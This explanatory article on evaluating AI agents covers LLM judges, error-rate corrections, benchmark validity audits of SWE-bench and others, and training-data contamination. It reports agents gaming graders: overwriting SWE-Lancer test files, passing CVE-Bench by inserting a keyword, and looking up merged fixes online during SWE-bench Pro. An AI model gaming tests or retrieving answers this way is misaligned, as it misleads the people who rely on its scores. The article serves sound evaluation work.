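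The final test measures the judge's *true positive rate*, the share of real failures it flags, and its *true negative rate*, the share of good conversations it passes. Suppose the expert has marked 200 conversations and the team has kept 90 of them for the test, 40 with a made-up reason and 50 without. The judge flags 34 of the 40 (85%) and passes 45 of the 50 (90%). With only 40 failures, the standard error of the true positive rate is almost 6 points, so the true figure could easily be 75% or 95%.

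These rates look good until the judge meets live conversations, where failures are rarer. If the agent made up a reason in 50 of 1,000 refusals, the judge would catch about 43 of them and raise 95 false alarms. Fewer than a third of its alarms would be real, and its reported failure rate of about 14% would be almost three times the true one. The team can correct for this:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (true positive rate − false-alarm rate)

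With 13.75% of conversations flagged and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the estimated failure rate is 0.0375 / 0.75, or 5%. Plain agreement with the expert would be a poor measure of the judge here, because a judge that passed every conversation would agree with the expert 95% of the time.

The expert's labels also contain mistakes. In *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, Eugene Yan reports often seeing a Cohen's kappa of only 0.2 to 0.3 between human raters (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and says tired raters can miss half of the defects after hundreds of examples. Husain and Shankar recommend that small and medium-sized companies let one expert decide. That settles disagreements between raters but doesn't reduce the expert's fatigue, so it is still worth having a second person grade a sample independently.

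### Why the criteria change

People also change their minds about what counts as a failure while they are grading. Shankar and colleagues (2024) named this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine practitioners use a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's output. The model had to pick out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. Five practitioners wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, first required every item in an answer to be a proper noun, then relaxed this to "most" after seeing how often the model included other things.

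Two other participants both had a rule against hashtags but meant different things by it. One didn't want the model to pick out "Nike" at all if the tweet contained "#Nike", while the other wanted "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and so matched what only one of them meant.

The nine volunteers each had up to 40 minutes with the tool, and none was working on a product in use, so the study shows that criteria drift happens but not how common it is. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have let the volunteers settle on fixed criteria, because they were adapting their criteria to the model's outputs, which would change with a new model or prompt.

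The refund expert may go through the same thing. After reading 40 refusals, the expert notices that customers with a faulty jacket could have had a free repair and that the agent never mentions it. Refusals that leave out the repair should now fail, even if they passed earlier. The team has to change the judge's instructions, re-mark the earlier conversations and retest the judge. This is why Husain and Shankar advise against writing detailed grading criteria before reading any conversations.

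The same study found some evidence that people should choose the criteria. It compared checks devised by a fully automatic system with checks based on criteria a person had confirmed. On product descriptions, four of the human-guided checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, while nine automatic checks caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs. On a medical task, neither set had an advantage. The researchers chose the criteria and graded the outputs themselves, which probably helped the human-guided checks.

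### Capability sets and regression sets

The team keeps two sets of tasks. A *capability set* contains tasks the agent still often fails, and shows whether changes are improving the agent. A *regression set* contains tasks the agent already passes, and shows whether a change has broken anything. Its pass rate should be close to 100%, so even a few failures are worth investigating.

Tasks can move from the capability set to the regression set. At first, the refund agent might hand the coffee machine case to staff in only one trial out of five. The task belongs in the capability set while the team rewrites the instructions and improves the tool for opening cases. Once the agent has passed every trial for several releases, the task moves to the regression set, which the team runs whenever it changes the product. The team shouldn't move a task after just one set of five passing trials, because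 an agent with a true pass rate of 75% will pass five in a row about one time in four.

Anthropic reports that Descript, whose agent edits videos, keeps two separate sets for these purposes. Descript builds tests from its users' projects. In *Evals for subjective, stateful agents*, a 2026 conference talk, Zhu and Arasanipalai of Descript said that by replaying those projects, the company can measure in under six hours how a new model affects quality, cost and speed.

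Husain and Shankar are less keen than Anthropic on keeping tasks that the agent always passes. They would run a cheap code check on every change even if it never fails, but would run an expensive judge less often, or drop it, once it stops finding problems. They make an exception for checks on failures that would do serious harm. By that standard, the shop would permanently keep its check on refunds over $100, which would cost little to run because it only queries a database.

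Adding and removing tasks makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. If the team needs the comparison, it can run the old version of the agent on the new set. To follow progress over a year or more, Husain and Shankar would use business metrics, such as how many customers leave.

### What 50 tasks can detect

Suppose the team rewrites the agent's instructions and runs the same 50 tasks before and after. Eight tasks that failed before now pass, and two that passed before now fail, so the score rises by 12 percentage points.

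This is a paired comparison, so only the ten tasks that changed matter. If the rewrite made no real difference, each of the ten would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like ten tosses of a coin. The chance of eight or more heads is

(45 + 10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 56/1,024 ≈ 5.5%

Doubling this, to count equally lopsided results in the other direction, gives an exact two-sided *p* of 0.11. Researchers usually require a *p* below 0.05, so a 12-point gain on 50 tasks could still be luck. The same pattern on 100 tasks, with 16 fixed and four broken, would give a *p* of about 0.01.

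Small sets can be enough early on because early changes have big effects. If the agent's first instructions left out the 30-day limit, adding it might fix 15 tasks and break three, which gives a *p* of about 0.008. Fixing six tasks and breaking none would also meet the usual 0.05 threshold, with a *p* of about 0.03. Raykar's *Minimum Viable Benchmark* likewise argues that teams need large sets only to find small effects, and suggests starting with a spreadsheet and a couple of hours in one room. On Raykar's own internal set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than GPT-5 at checking whether finished software met its users' requirements, a difference that wasn't obvious from public scores.

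As the agent matures, changes to it have smaller effects, so the evaluation set has to grow. The team would need about 1,600 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that fixes 5% of tasks and breaks 3%.

Even when the numbers are inconclusive, the team can read the ten transcripts. If the agent should have refused the request in both of the newly broken tasks, the rewrite may have made it too generous. The team can check by running those two tasks another 20 times with each version. It should be wary of repeating this too often on the same 50 tasks, because the agent may come to do better on those tasks than with real customers.

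### What teams do in practice

Most teams seem to work without their own evaluation set. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in use or on trial with real users. It draws on interviews with 20 development teams and 306 survey responses, 86 of them about systems in production or pilot use, all collected between April and November 2025. Of the 20 teams, 15 had no set of tasks with expected results and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Of the other five, one had experts write and label a set from scratch, and four built theirs from existing tests, logs and support tickets.

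Some teams had good reasons for not building an evaluation set. In regulated fields such as health insurance, building one took months of collecting and labelling data. One company's agents differed so much from client to client that no single set would have suited them all. Other teams had to wait a long time to learn whether an agent was right, because the only evidence was a later financial loss or a delayed approval for a patient.

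Of the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% had people check outputs, 52% used an LLM judge and 42% used fixed rules (respondents could choose more than one). All the interviewed teams that used a judge combined it with human review, and two described sending experts the cases where the judge was unsure, plus a random sample of the rest. Pan and colleagues found many of their participants through professional networks, and present the results as evidence of how teams work rather than as estimates for the whole industry.

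In December 2025 and January 2026, Lu and colleagues asked 50 companies connected with one startup accelerator whether, after a model update or prompt change, they were confident that the new version was better. Of these, 27 replied.

| Answer | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 7 | 25.9% |
| Low confidence | 17 | 63.0% |
| No confidence | 2 | 7.4% |
| Not applicable yet | 1 | 3.7% |

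Only three of the 27 companies had a structured test set with automatic grading. Nine checked a few standard examples by hand, and seven had no explicit criteria. In 19 companies, developers did the testing alongside their other work. The survey can't show whether better tests would give these companies more confidence, because the reported answers pair high confidence with having an established evaluation system and low confidence with lacking one, so the two can't be separated. The companies were also young, and nearly a third were still testing a concept or running an internal pilot.

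The benchmark that Lu and colleagues built alongside the survey suggests why such companies can't simply use someone else's tests. They interviewed the seven partner companies about their needs, wrote these up as tasks and revised the tasks with the companies' experts. Agents averaged 62 out of 100 on technology research but 30 on human resources work such as choosing which job applicants to interview, so a recruitment company would learn little from an average of the two scores.

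### Can live use replace a test set?

Some developers think a team can do without most of this work. Raindrop, which sells software for monitoring agents and admits its interest in the argument, makes this case in *Thoughts on Evals*. It mainly argues that a team adds a task after finding a failure, so the set becomes a list of problems the team already knows about. Raindrop says users ask for things nobody predicted, and only monitoring will show how the agent handles them. It suggests that when a new model comes out, a team can switch 1% of its users to it and watch for signs of frustration. Normcore Tech, a newsletter that doesn't sell a monitoring product, takes a similar view in *Walking around the app* (2025). It treats a daily check of live outputs as the minimum for any serious product, and offline testing as an extra for teams with the resources to do it.

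Raindrop is right that a stored set can't reveal a failure nobody has thought of, so error analysis starts from real conversations and goes back to them. But live testing needs a lot of users. If 5% of the refund agent's conversations end in a complaint and the team hopes a new version will cut this to 4%, it needs about 7,000 conversations with each version to have a good chance of seeing the difference. A/B tests can give answers in hours, as Raindrop says, if a product has millions of users, but a shop with 200 conversations a day would need ten weeks. Live testing also exposes customers to the new version's mistakes, and some of these, such as paying refunds that nobody is entitled to, will rarely show up in complaints. Raindrop would still keep about 100 test cases to catch known problems before a release.

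Using the product inside the company is another possible substitute, and the Claude Code team has relied on it heavily. Anthropic says the team began by making quick changes based on feedback from staff and outside users, and added tests later, starting with narrow matters such as keeping answers short. According to *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), by July 2026 the team was giving each new feature to Anthropic's employees first and releasing it only if enough of them used it and kept using it.

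The Claude Code team runs tests to decide whether a new model or prompt is safe to adopt. Cat Wu, one of the two team members whom Willison interviewed, said that before switching to a new model they run it on the whole set of tests to make sure it beats the old one. When the automatic code reviewer lets through a change that causes an incident, the team adds that change to the reviewer's tests. They also write tests for behaviour that users complain about, such as Claude Code telling people to go to bed, or stopping after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether it should continue. Wu said that even with these tests, they didn't have "complete confidence" that a change to the prompt was an improvement.

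## Whether tasks and graders measure the ability they name

In the invented shop, the refund agent kept failing the jug task because the person who wrote it had forgotten the postage. Public benchmarks contain mistakes of the same kind, and someone who sees only the final score can't tell them from real failures. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions for a sound test:

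- *Task validity*: an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability under test.
- *Outcome validity*: the grader gives a pass if and only if the agent really succeeded.

The jug task lacks outcome validity because the agent paid the right amount but the grader marked it as failing. A task lacks task validity if an agent can take a shortcut, such as reading an answer file it can access, or if no agent could succeed, for example because a website the task depends on has closed.

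### Construct validity

Both conditions concern single tasks, but people usually want to use a score to judge something broader, such as skill at software engineering. Psychologists met this problem when they built tests for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Their term *construct validity*, applied to a benchmark, means how well a score supports claims about the ability the benchmark is named for.

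A benchmark can meet both of Zhu and colleagues' conditions on every task and still have low construct validity. Even if every test in SWE-bench Verified were perfect, the score would mostly measure how well a model fixes small bugs in 12 Python projects. It would be weak evidence of how well the model can design a new system.

Construct validity has several parts. A test has *content validity* if its tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability, and *predictive validity* if its scores forecast later performance. It has *convergent validity* if its scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability, and *discriminant validity* if they don't agree with those from tests of different abilities. Public benchmarks do much better on convergent than on discriminant validity. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so a high score on a coding test may show general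 capability more than coding skill.

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their tasks from material that was easy to get. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, so the percentages are rough. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference.

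Bean and colleagues use AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, to show how convenient material can mislead. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on AIME questions wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models. Their review recommends, among other things, sampling tasks from a defined range, testing side skills such as output formatting separately, and studying whether failures come from the ability in question or something else.

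Construct validity also depends on what the reader wants to know. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) listed what a government office would need from a benchmark before it adopted an agent. Their criteria include realistic public administration tasks, linked as they would be in a real process, and measures of cost and of fairness between groups of citizens. They used a language model to help sort 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks and found none that met every criterion. The list is demanding, and most of those benchmarks were never meant for government offices, but an official who picks an agent by its benchmark score is relying on a test that doesn't cover everything the office needs to know.

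### Ten agent benchmarks and a checklist

Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

A well-known example comes from τ-bench. In some of its tasks, a customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should leave the database unchanged. The grader passes both an agent that understood the rules and refused and one that did nothing at all. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35%. In the shop tasks, where fewer requests were impossible, doing nothing would pass only 6%.

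| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline tasks) | The grader accepts inaction on impossible requests | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (paid programming jobs) | Agents can overwrite the test files, even though these are in a password-protected archive | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or its layout in memory | About 31 points too high |
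| WebArena (tasks on websites) | The text search ignores wrong additions to an answer, and the LLM judge accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (tasks in the Chrome browser) | Websites have changed since the benchmark came out, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one leading agent |

The team turned what it had learned into a three-part checklist. The part on task validity covers whether the instructions name the right software versions, whether each trial starts in a clean environment, whether the agent is kept from accessing the answers, and whether an automatic solver can complete the task. Testers should also investigate odd results. If agents fail easy tasks and pass only hard ones, the easy tasks may be faulty and the hard ones may contain a shortcut.

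The checks in the part on outcome validity depend on the type of grader. A program that searches the agent's reply for the right answer should accept the same answer in other words, detect a "not" in front of it, and reject a reply that lists every possible answer. A person should check unit tests, and developers should measure how much of the code the tests exercise. A grader that inspects a database should allow for every acceptable final state and look for changes the agent should not have made. Developers should provide evidence that an LLM judge is accurate. Under the third part, benchmark developers should report the flaws they couldn't remove and estimate the effect of those flaws.

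Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications with known security holes. In one kind of attack, the agent adds a command to a database query so that the database pauses if a guess about its contents is right, then times the reply. The grader looked for the word SLEEP in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. This inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

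Agents passed one type of attack in every practice round, which revealed a second flaw. The agent was supposed to trick the web application into contacting a forbidden server, but the grader checked only that something had contacted the server, so the agent could pass by contacting it directly. Fixing this flaw lowered success rates by 10%. Together, the two fixes removed 33 percentage points of overestimation, less than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because some trials had benefited from both flaws.

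### How grading errors change a score

Two error rates determine how far a faulty grader distorts a score. Let *s* be the true success rate, *a* the share of right answers that the grader rejects, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

observed rate = *s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*b*

Suppose *a* is 0.10 and *b* is 0.15.

| True success rate | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Observed rate |
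|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 15% | 15% |
| 60% | 54% | 6% | 60% |
| 70% | 63% | 4.5% | 67.5% |
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 90% |

At a true success rate of 60%, the two errors cancel out, so the score is right even though a tenth of the passes are undeserved. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the errors always cancel at *b*/(*a* + *b*). A grader with fixed error rates therefore overstates the success rate of agents below that point and understates it for agents above.

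The errors also multiply every true gap between agents by 1 − *a* − *b*, here 0.75, so a real lead of 10 points appears as 7.5. A tester would need almost 80% more tasks to detect the lead with the same confidence. The benchmark also saturates at 90%, the score a perfect system would get. Running more trials doesn't help, because a test that rejects a valid solution will reject it every time.

If the error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate, as the shop did when it corrected its LLM judge's failure rate. An observed rate of 67.5% gives a true rate of (0.675 − 0.15)/0.75, or 70%. Lee and colleagues show how to account for uncertainty in the estimated error rates when calculating the result.

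The correction can mislead if the grader makes different errors with different agents. Suppose agent A truly solves 70% of the tasks, but often in unusual ways, so the tests reject 20% of its right answers. Agent B solves 65% in ways close to the reference solution, and the tests reject only 5% of its right answers. If the tests accept 15% of wrong answers from both agents (*b* = 0.15), A scores 60.5% and B scores 67%. Correcting both scores with the same pair of error rates would still rank B above A.

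*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that, with real models, an LLM judge's accuracy can depend on whose answers it grades. On a set of biology questions, one judge was barely better than chance at grading one model's answers (1 − *a* − *b* was 0.09, where *a* and *b* are the judge's two error rates) and clearly better with another's (0.38). On the same subject, a correction that used one set of error rates for both models indicated with high confidence that the worse model was better. A team that compares two models with a judge should therefore have people label a sample of answers from each.

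### OpenAI's two audits

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. OpenAI judged that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had serious flaws. In 49, the tests were too *narrow* because they required details of one particular solution. In 26, the tests were too *wide* because they checked for things the task didn't specify. The remaining seven had various other problems.

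One of the narrow tests comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code that can also draw diagrams of the classes in a codebase. A user filed an issue complaining that the diagrams ignored *type hints*, notes in the code that specify what kind of value a variable holds. The human fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention that name, but the test file imports the function in its first lines. If an agent makes the diagrams show type hints correctly but doesn't write a helper with that name, the import fails and the tests never run.

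One task from SymPy, an algebra library, has tests that cover more than the task describes. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` finds whole numbers *x* for which *x*ⁿ leaves the same remainder as a given number when divided by *p*. The issue in the task reports that the function misses the answer *x* = 0. For example, it should return 0 as a fifth root of 17 × 17 when *p* is 17, because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave no remainder. The pull request that fixed this also resolved two other issues and made the function work when *p* is not prime. The agent sees only the report about the missing zero, but the tests cover all three issues. OpenAI's models often fixed the issue described but failed the tests for the other two.

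Such mismatches arise easily when tasks are built from real software projects. Maintainers and contributors often settle what a change should do in a long discussion, and the contributor then writes tests for that particular change. Those tests weren't designed to fairly assess someone who has seen only the first message.

OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some of the solutions in training, and recommended that developers report scores on SWE-bench Pro instead. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks. The post reported that tests were often too lenient. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied one. In another task, the project had a bug when its developers wrote the tests, so an agent had to reproduce the bug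 to pass.

OpenAI published its second audit on July 8 (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). An automatic filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as suspect, and OpenAI put those through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were found to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

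The best published pass rate at the time was 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests can explain some of those passes but not all, because the engineers named them as the main problem in only 9.4% of the benchmark. The model must also have passed some tasks whose tests demanded unstated details. It may have guessed the details or already known the solution, and either way the pass is poor evidence of skill.

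*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a repaired version published in October by Scale AI and Reflection AI. The companies repaired 391 of the original 731 tasks and discarded 89, about two-thirds in total. More than half of those changes concerned only the grading scripts or the test environment. Excluding these and some miscellaneous edits leaves 212 tasks (29% of the original set) with a problem in the instructions or the tests, which is close to OpenAI's estimate.

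Most of the repaired instructions needed only a short addition. In one task, agents followed the instructions and reported an application's name as "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". The repair added an instruction to omit ".app". A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, then had to solve the task from the new text alone.

Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version of SWE-bench Pro, so almost none of them can still be impossible. Part of the original's difficulty came from its mistakes, and without them the leading models are close to saturating the benchmark.

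### How common the flaws are

The 59.4% figure is the flaw rate among 138 tasks that OpenAI chose from those a strong model kept failing. Tests that reject correct answers will be more common among such tasks, so the figure doesn't apply to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the flaw rate for the whole benchmark would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%.

An earlier estimate, made by Brand and Denain in 2025, was even lower, at 5 to 10% of the whole benchmark flawed. They based it on 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five systems had solved, and judged 14 of those 40 (35%) invalid. They deliberately used a strict standard, so leniency probably doesn't explain the gap between their estimate and OpenAI's. Their sample was smaller, and OpenAI assigned six engineers to every task.

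This objection is weaker against the second audit, whose percentages are shares of all 731 tasks. The engineers reviewed only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so they could have missed flaws in the rest. A reader of the LessWrong post later audited the entire set and estimated that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's figure, but it doesn't count tasks with lenient tests.

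Sampling from failures also overlooks tests that accept wrong answers, because agents pass those tasks and nobody looks at them. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. In the worked example above, with *b* at 0.15 and a true success rate of 60%, the equivalent figure is 10%.

Stricter tests catch more incorrect patches but can also reject more correct ones. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method that automatically adds tests to SWE-bench Verified. Its developers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that only the reference solution, or something very like it, would pass. After they corrected these, the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. They examined 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47% to faulty logic and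 35% to incomplete fixes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cautions that the 20% figure depends on whether the new tests are correct.

### Cheaper audits

Until recently, finding these flaws took much skilled labour. Repairing SWE-bench Pro took 404 hours of work by 23 engineers, even with AI agents choosing which tasks to examine. Language models can now do much of the searching. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used models to compare the instructions, solutions and grading code of 50 complex bioinformatics tasks, which cost less than $15. On another scientific benchmark, the same method found 12 problems that the benchmark's authors confirmed.

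*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks using Claude Opus 4.7. The audit reported major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. The share ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety, and was 14.1% in coding. The audit also flagged the Pylint and SymPy tasks.

Those percentages include false alarms. On Terminal-Bench 2, the method found 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers had independently decided to fix. Wang and colleagues checked 11 of its findings on other tasks by hand and fully confirmed eight. An audit like this helps people decide which tasks to review, but it is less reliable for estimating how many are broken.

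An audit can reduce false alarms by requiring proof that a test rejects correct solutions. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) does this for SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built much like SWE-bench. A model that flags a test as too strict must write a different, valid fix and show that the test rejects it. By this standard, 1,091 of 2,265 tasks had tests that would fail a correct solution. Two families of models judged the evidence, and they still disagreed about 128 of those tasks.

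Because audits require few resources, it is reasonable to expect more from people who publish scores. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, a list of hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

### Which flaws an internal set shares

A product team's own tasks can have nearly all of these faults. Unstated requirements are a particular danger because the task writers know the product's rules so well that they forget to write them down, as with the jug's postage. If the team grades an agent with the tests that came with finished code, it will have the same narrow and wide tests as SWE-bench.

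The environment can also go out of date. If the shop extends its refund period from 30 days to 60, the customer with the 47-day-old jacket is entitled to a refund, but an agent that pays it will fail until someone updates the task. The team can do that the same day, whereas the maintainers of a public benchmark have to consider everyone who has already published a score.

Lenient graders are harder to notice, since nobody has a reason to read the transcripts of trials that pass. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The company used an automatic check to decide whether the agent passed each test conversation. In one batch of 100, the check reported no failures, but human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects. Many of the problems reviewers found in the agent involved more than one message, such as losing track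 of the basket or mishandling a customer's confirmation.

In a set of 220 conversations, the company's LLM judge wrote 114 notes about such problems with confirmations or baskets. But it could score only whether the agent understood the request, kept to the brand's tone, and personalised the service, and it filed 113 of the notes under tone. The final check did not use the judge's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. The correction formula is no use here, because a check that never reports a failure gives no number to correct. The company needed people to read conversations that had passed, and then needed a category for each kind of fault they found.

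An internal set has a clear advantage in construct validity because it has to support a much narrower claim. A shop that wants to know whether its agent handles refunds well doesn't have to define "reasoning". It still needs tasks that represent its customers' requests, and it can't get those from complaints alone.

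## Leaked tasks, private tasks and company-run benchmarks

Even a fair task with an accurate grader gives a misleading score if the model was trained on the answer. *Contamination* means that a model's training data contains test tasks or their answers. It is hard to avoid when a benchmark uses public material, because developers train their models on much of the public web.

A SWE-bench task can leak in several ways. Once the maintainers merge the fix, every later copy of the project's code contains the answer. The release notes describe the change, and programmers discuss the bug on GitHub and elsewhere. People also copy whole test sets. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* mentions an agent that came across a copy of SWE-bench on the web, complete with hidden tests and human fixes. Deleting every such copy from the training data would still leave the project's code,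 the release notes and the discussions.

A model that has read a lot of Django code will be good at fixing bugs in Django, including new ones, so its familiarity with the project is a real skill and doesn't count as a leak. A memorised fix helps only with the bug it fixed. A tester can distinguish memorisation from skill by asking the model for details that nobody could work out from the task.

Some cases fall between general programming knowledge and a leaked answer. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, while working on the task, recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1. A programmer familiar with Django's history could know this too, but in this task it was also the missing part of the answer.

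### What OpenAI's probe found

OpenAI began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In a study published in February 2026, the company used GPT-5 to test whether three other models had memorized details of each task in the benchmark. It gave GPT-5 the task's identification number, description, human fix and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out memorized details, and it could change its prompts, the other model's instructions and the opening words of the other model's reply.

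After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". When the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the examples they published, one for each model.

| Model | What GPT-5 revealed | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | The task number and part of a sentence saying that Django's login code shouldn't query the database when the username is missing | The right file and function, and the exact new condition, which also covers a missing password |
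| Claude Opus 4.5 | The task number and the subject of an issue in Astropy, an astronomy library | The right file and function, a two-line comment word for word, and the four lines of code that the fix deleted |
| Gemini 3 Flash | The task number | Details of the issue, and the corrected pattern that Django uses to check usernames |

The Gemini example is the most convincing, because a task number contains no hint of what the bug was. The Astropy example is weaker than it looks, because the comment and the four deleted lines were in Astropy's public code before the fix. Opus could have learned them from an ordinary copy of the project, and an agent taking the test can read them anyway.

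OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training. The probe doesn't show how much this raised their scores. OpenAI published examples but didn't say how many tasks each model could recall. An agent taking the test also doesn't get 15 turns of prompting to help it recall a solution, and a model that remembers a fix might have been able to write it without having seen it.

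The 31 nearly impossible tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so if GPT-5.2 passed them all from memory, they added 6.2 points to its score. This is a rough estimate of the inflation. The true figure could be smaller if the model guessed some of the missing details, or larger if it also remembered answers to fair tasks.

OpenAI also said that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful gains in real software development. That may be right, but the probe can't establish it, because it tested only one model from each company, and measuring progress requires comparing older and newer models. The same method found fewer and milder leaks in SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

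### Looking up the answer during the test

An agent with internet access can look up the fix instead of remembering it. Jain had an AI auditor read the transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the known fix. It usually found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web. Sometimes it searched the project's stored history, because the copies Cursor was using still included later changes. In a task from another benchmark, the test machine had a version of the software newer than the bug, so the agent couldn't reproduce the problem. It worked out that someone had already fixed the bug and searched for the solution.

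Jain then removed the project history, blocked most internet access and ran the tests again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

A count of leaked answers is a poor measure of score inflation. Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, or about 55% of all tasks. If it had been unable to solve any of those tasks by itself, its score would have dropped by 55 points. It dropped by 14, so Opus could apparently have solved about three-quarters of them without retrieving the fix. Part of the 14-point drop may be due to losing legitimate help, such as online documentation.

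Leaks of this kind can badly distort comparisons between models, because some models use them much more than others. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the open environment and by 6.0 points in the closed one (both at maximum effort). Closing the environment therefore removed more than half of the apparent progress.

### Ways to keep the answers out

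Benchmark authors can put a *canary string*, a long random sequence of characters, in every file of a test set. Developers can then search their training data for the string and discard the files that contain it. This works only if developers run the search and everyone who copies the tasks also copies the string. It also doesn't filter out the original project's code, since the project's maintainers have no reason to add a canary. OpenAI recommends password-protecting published test sets as well, which keeps out web crawlers but doesn't stop a person from unlocking the files and reposting them.

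Another remedy is to use only tasks newer than the model's training data. A bug discovered in October can't be in data collected the previous June. But the next model's training data will include later material, so evaluators must keep finding new tasks. Two models with different cut-off dates may also have different sets of safe tasks, which makes the models harder to compare.

Authors can also write new tasks and keep them private. OpenAI does this in GDPval, where professionals write tasks from their own fields and trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI says this takes a lot of resources but is increasingly necessary. The tasks aren't fully private when the model runs on its maker's servers, because the tester has to send them to that company.

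### A case where public and private scores agreed

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) describes a way to have private tasks without storing any. The benchmark covers 41 kinds of problem in electric power engineering, such as calculating the current in a short circuit. Each kind has one public task and a program that makes new versions of it by choosing new numbers at random. The program starts from a *seed*, a number that determines all its random choices. Anyone can read the program, but only someone who has the seed knows which tasks it will produce. The program keeps a new task only if a reference solver can solve it. In a trial, all 328 new versions were solvable.

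In June 2026, three agents attempted the 41 public tasks and 41 new ones. The grader recalculates the physics, counts a solution as valid if it breaks no physical or operating limit, and scores it from 0 to 1 by how close it comes to the best possible solution.

| Agent | Valid, public tasks | Valid, new tasks | Mean score, public tasks | Mean score, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
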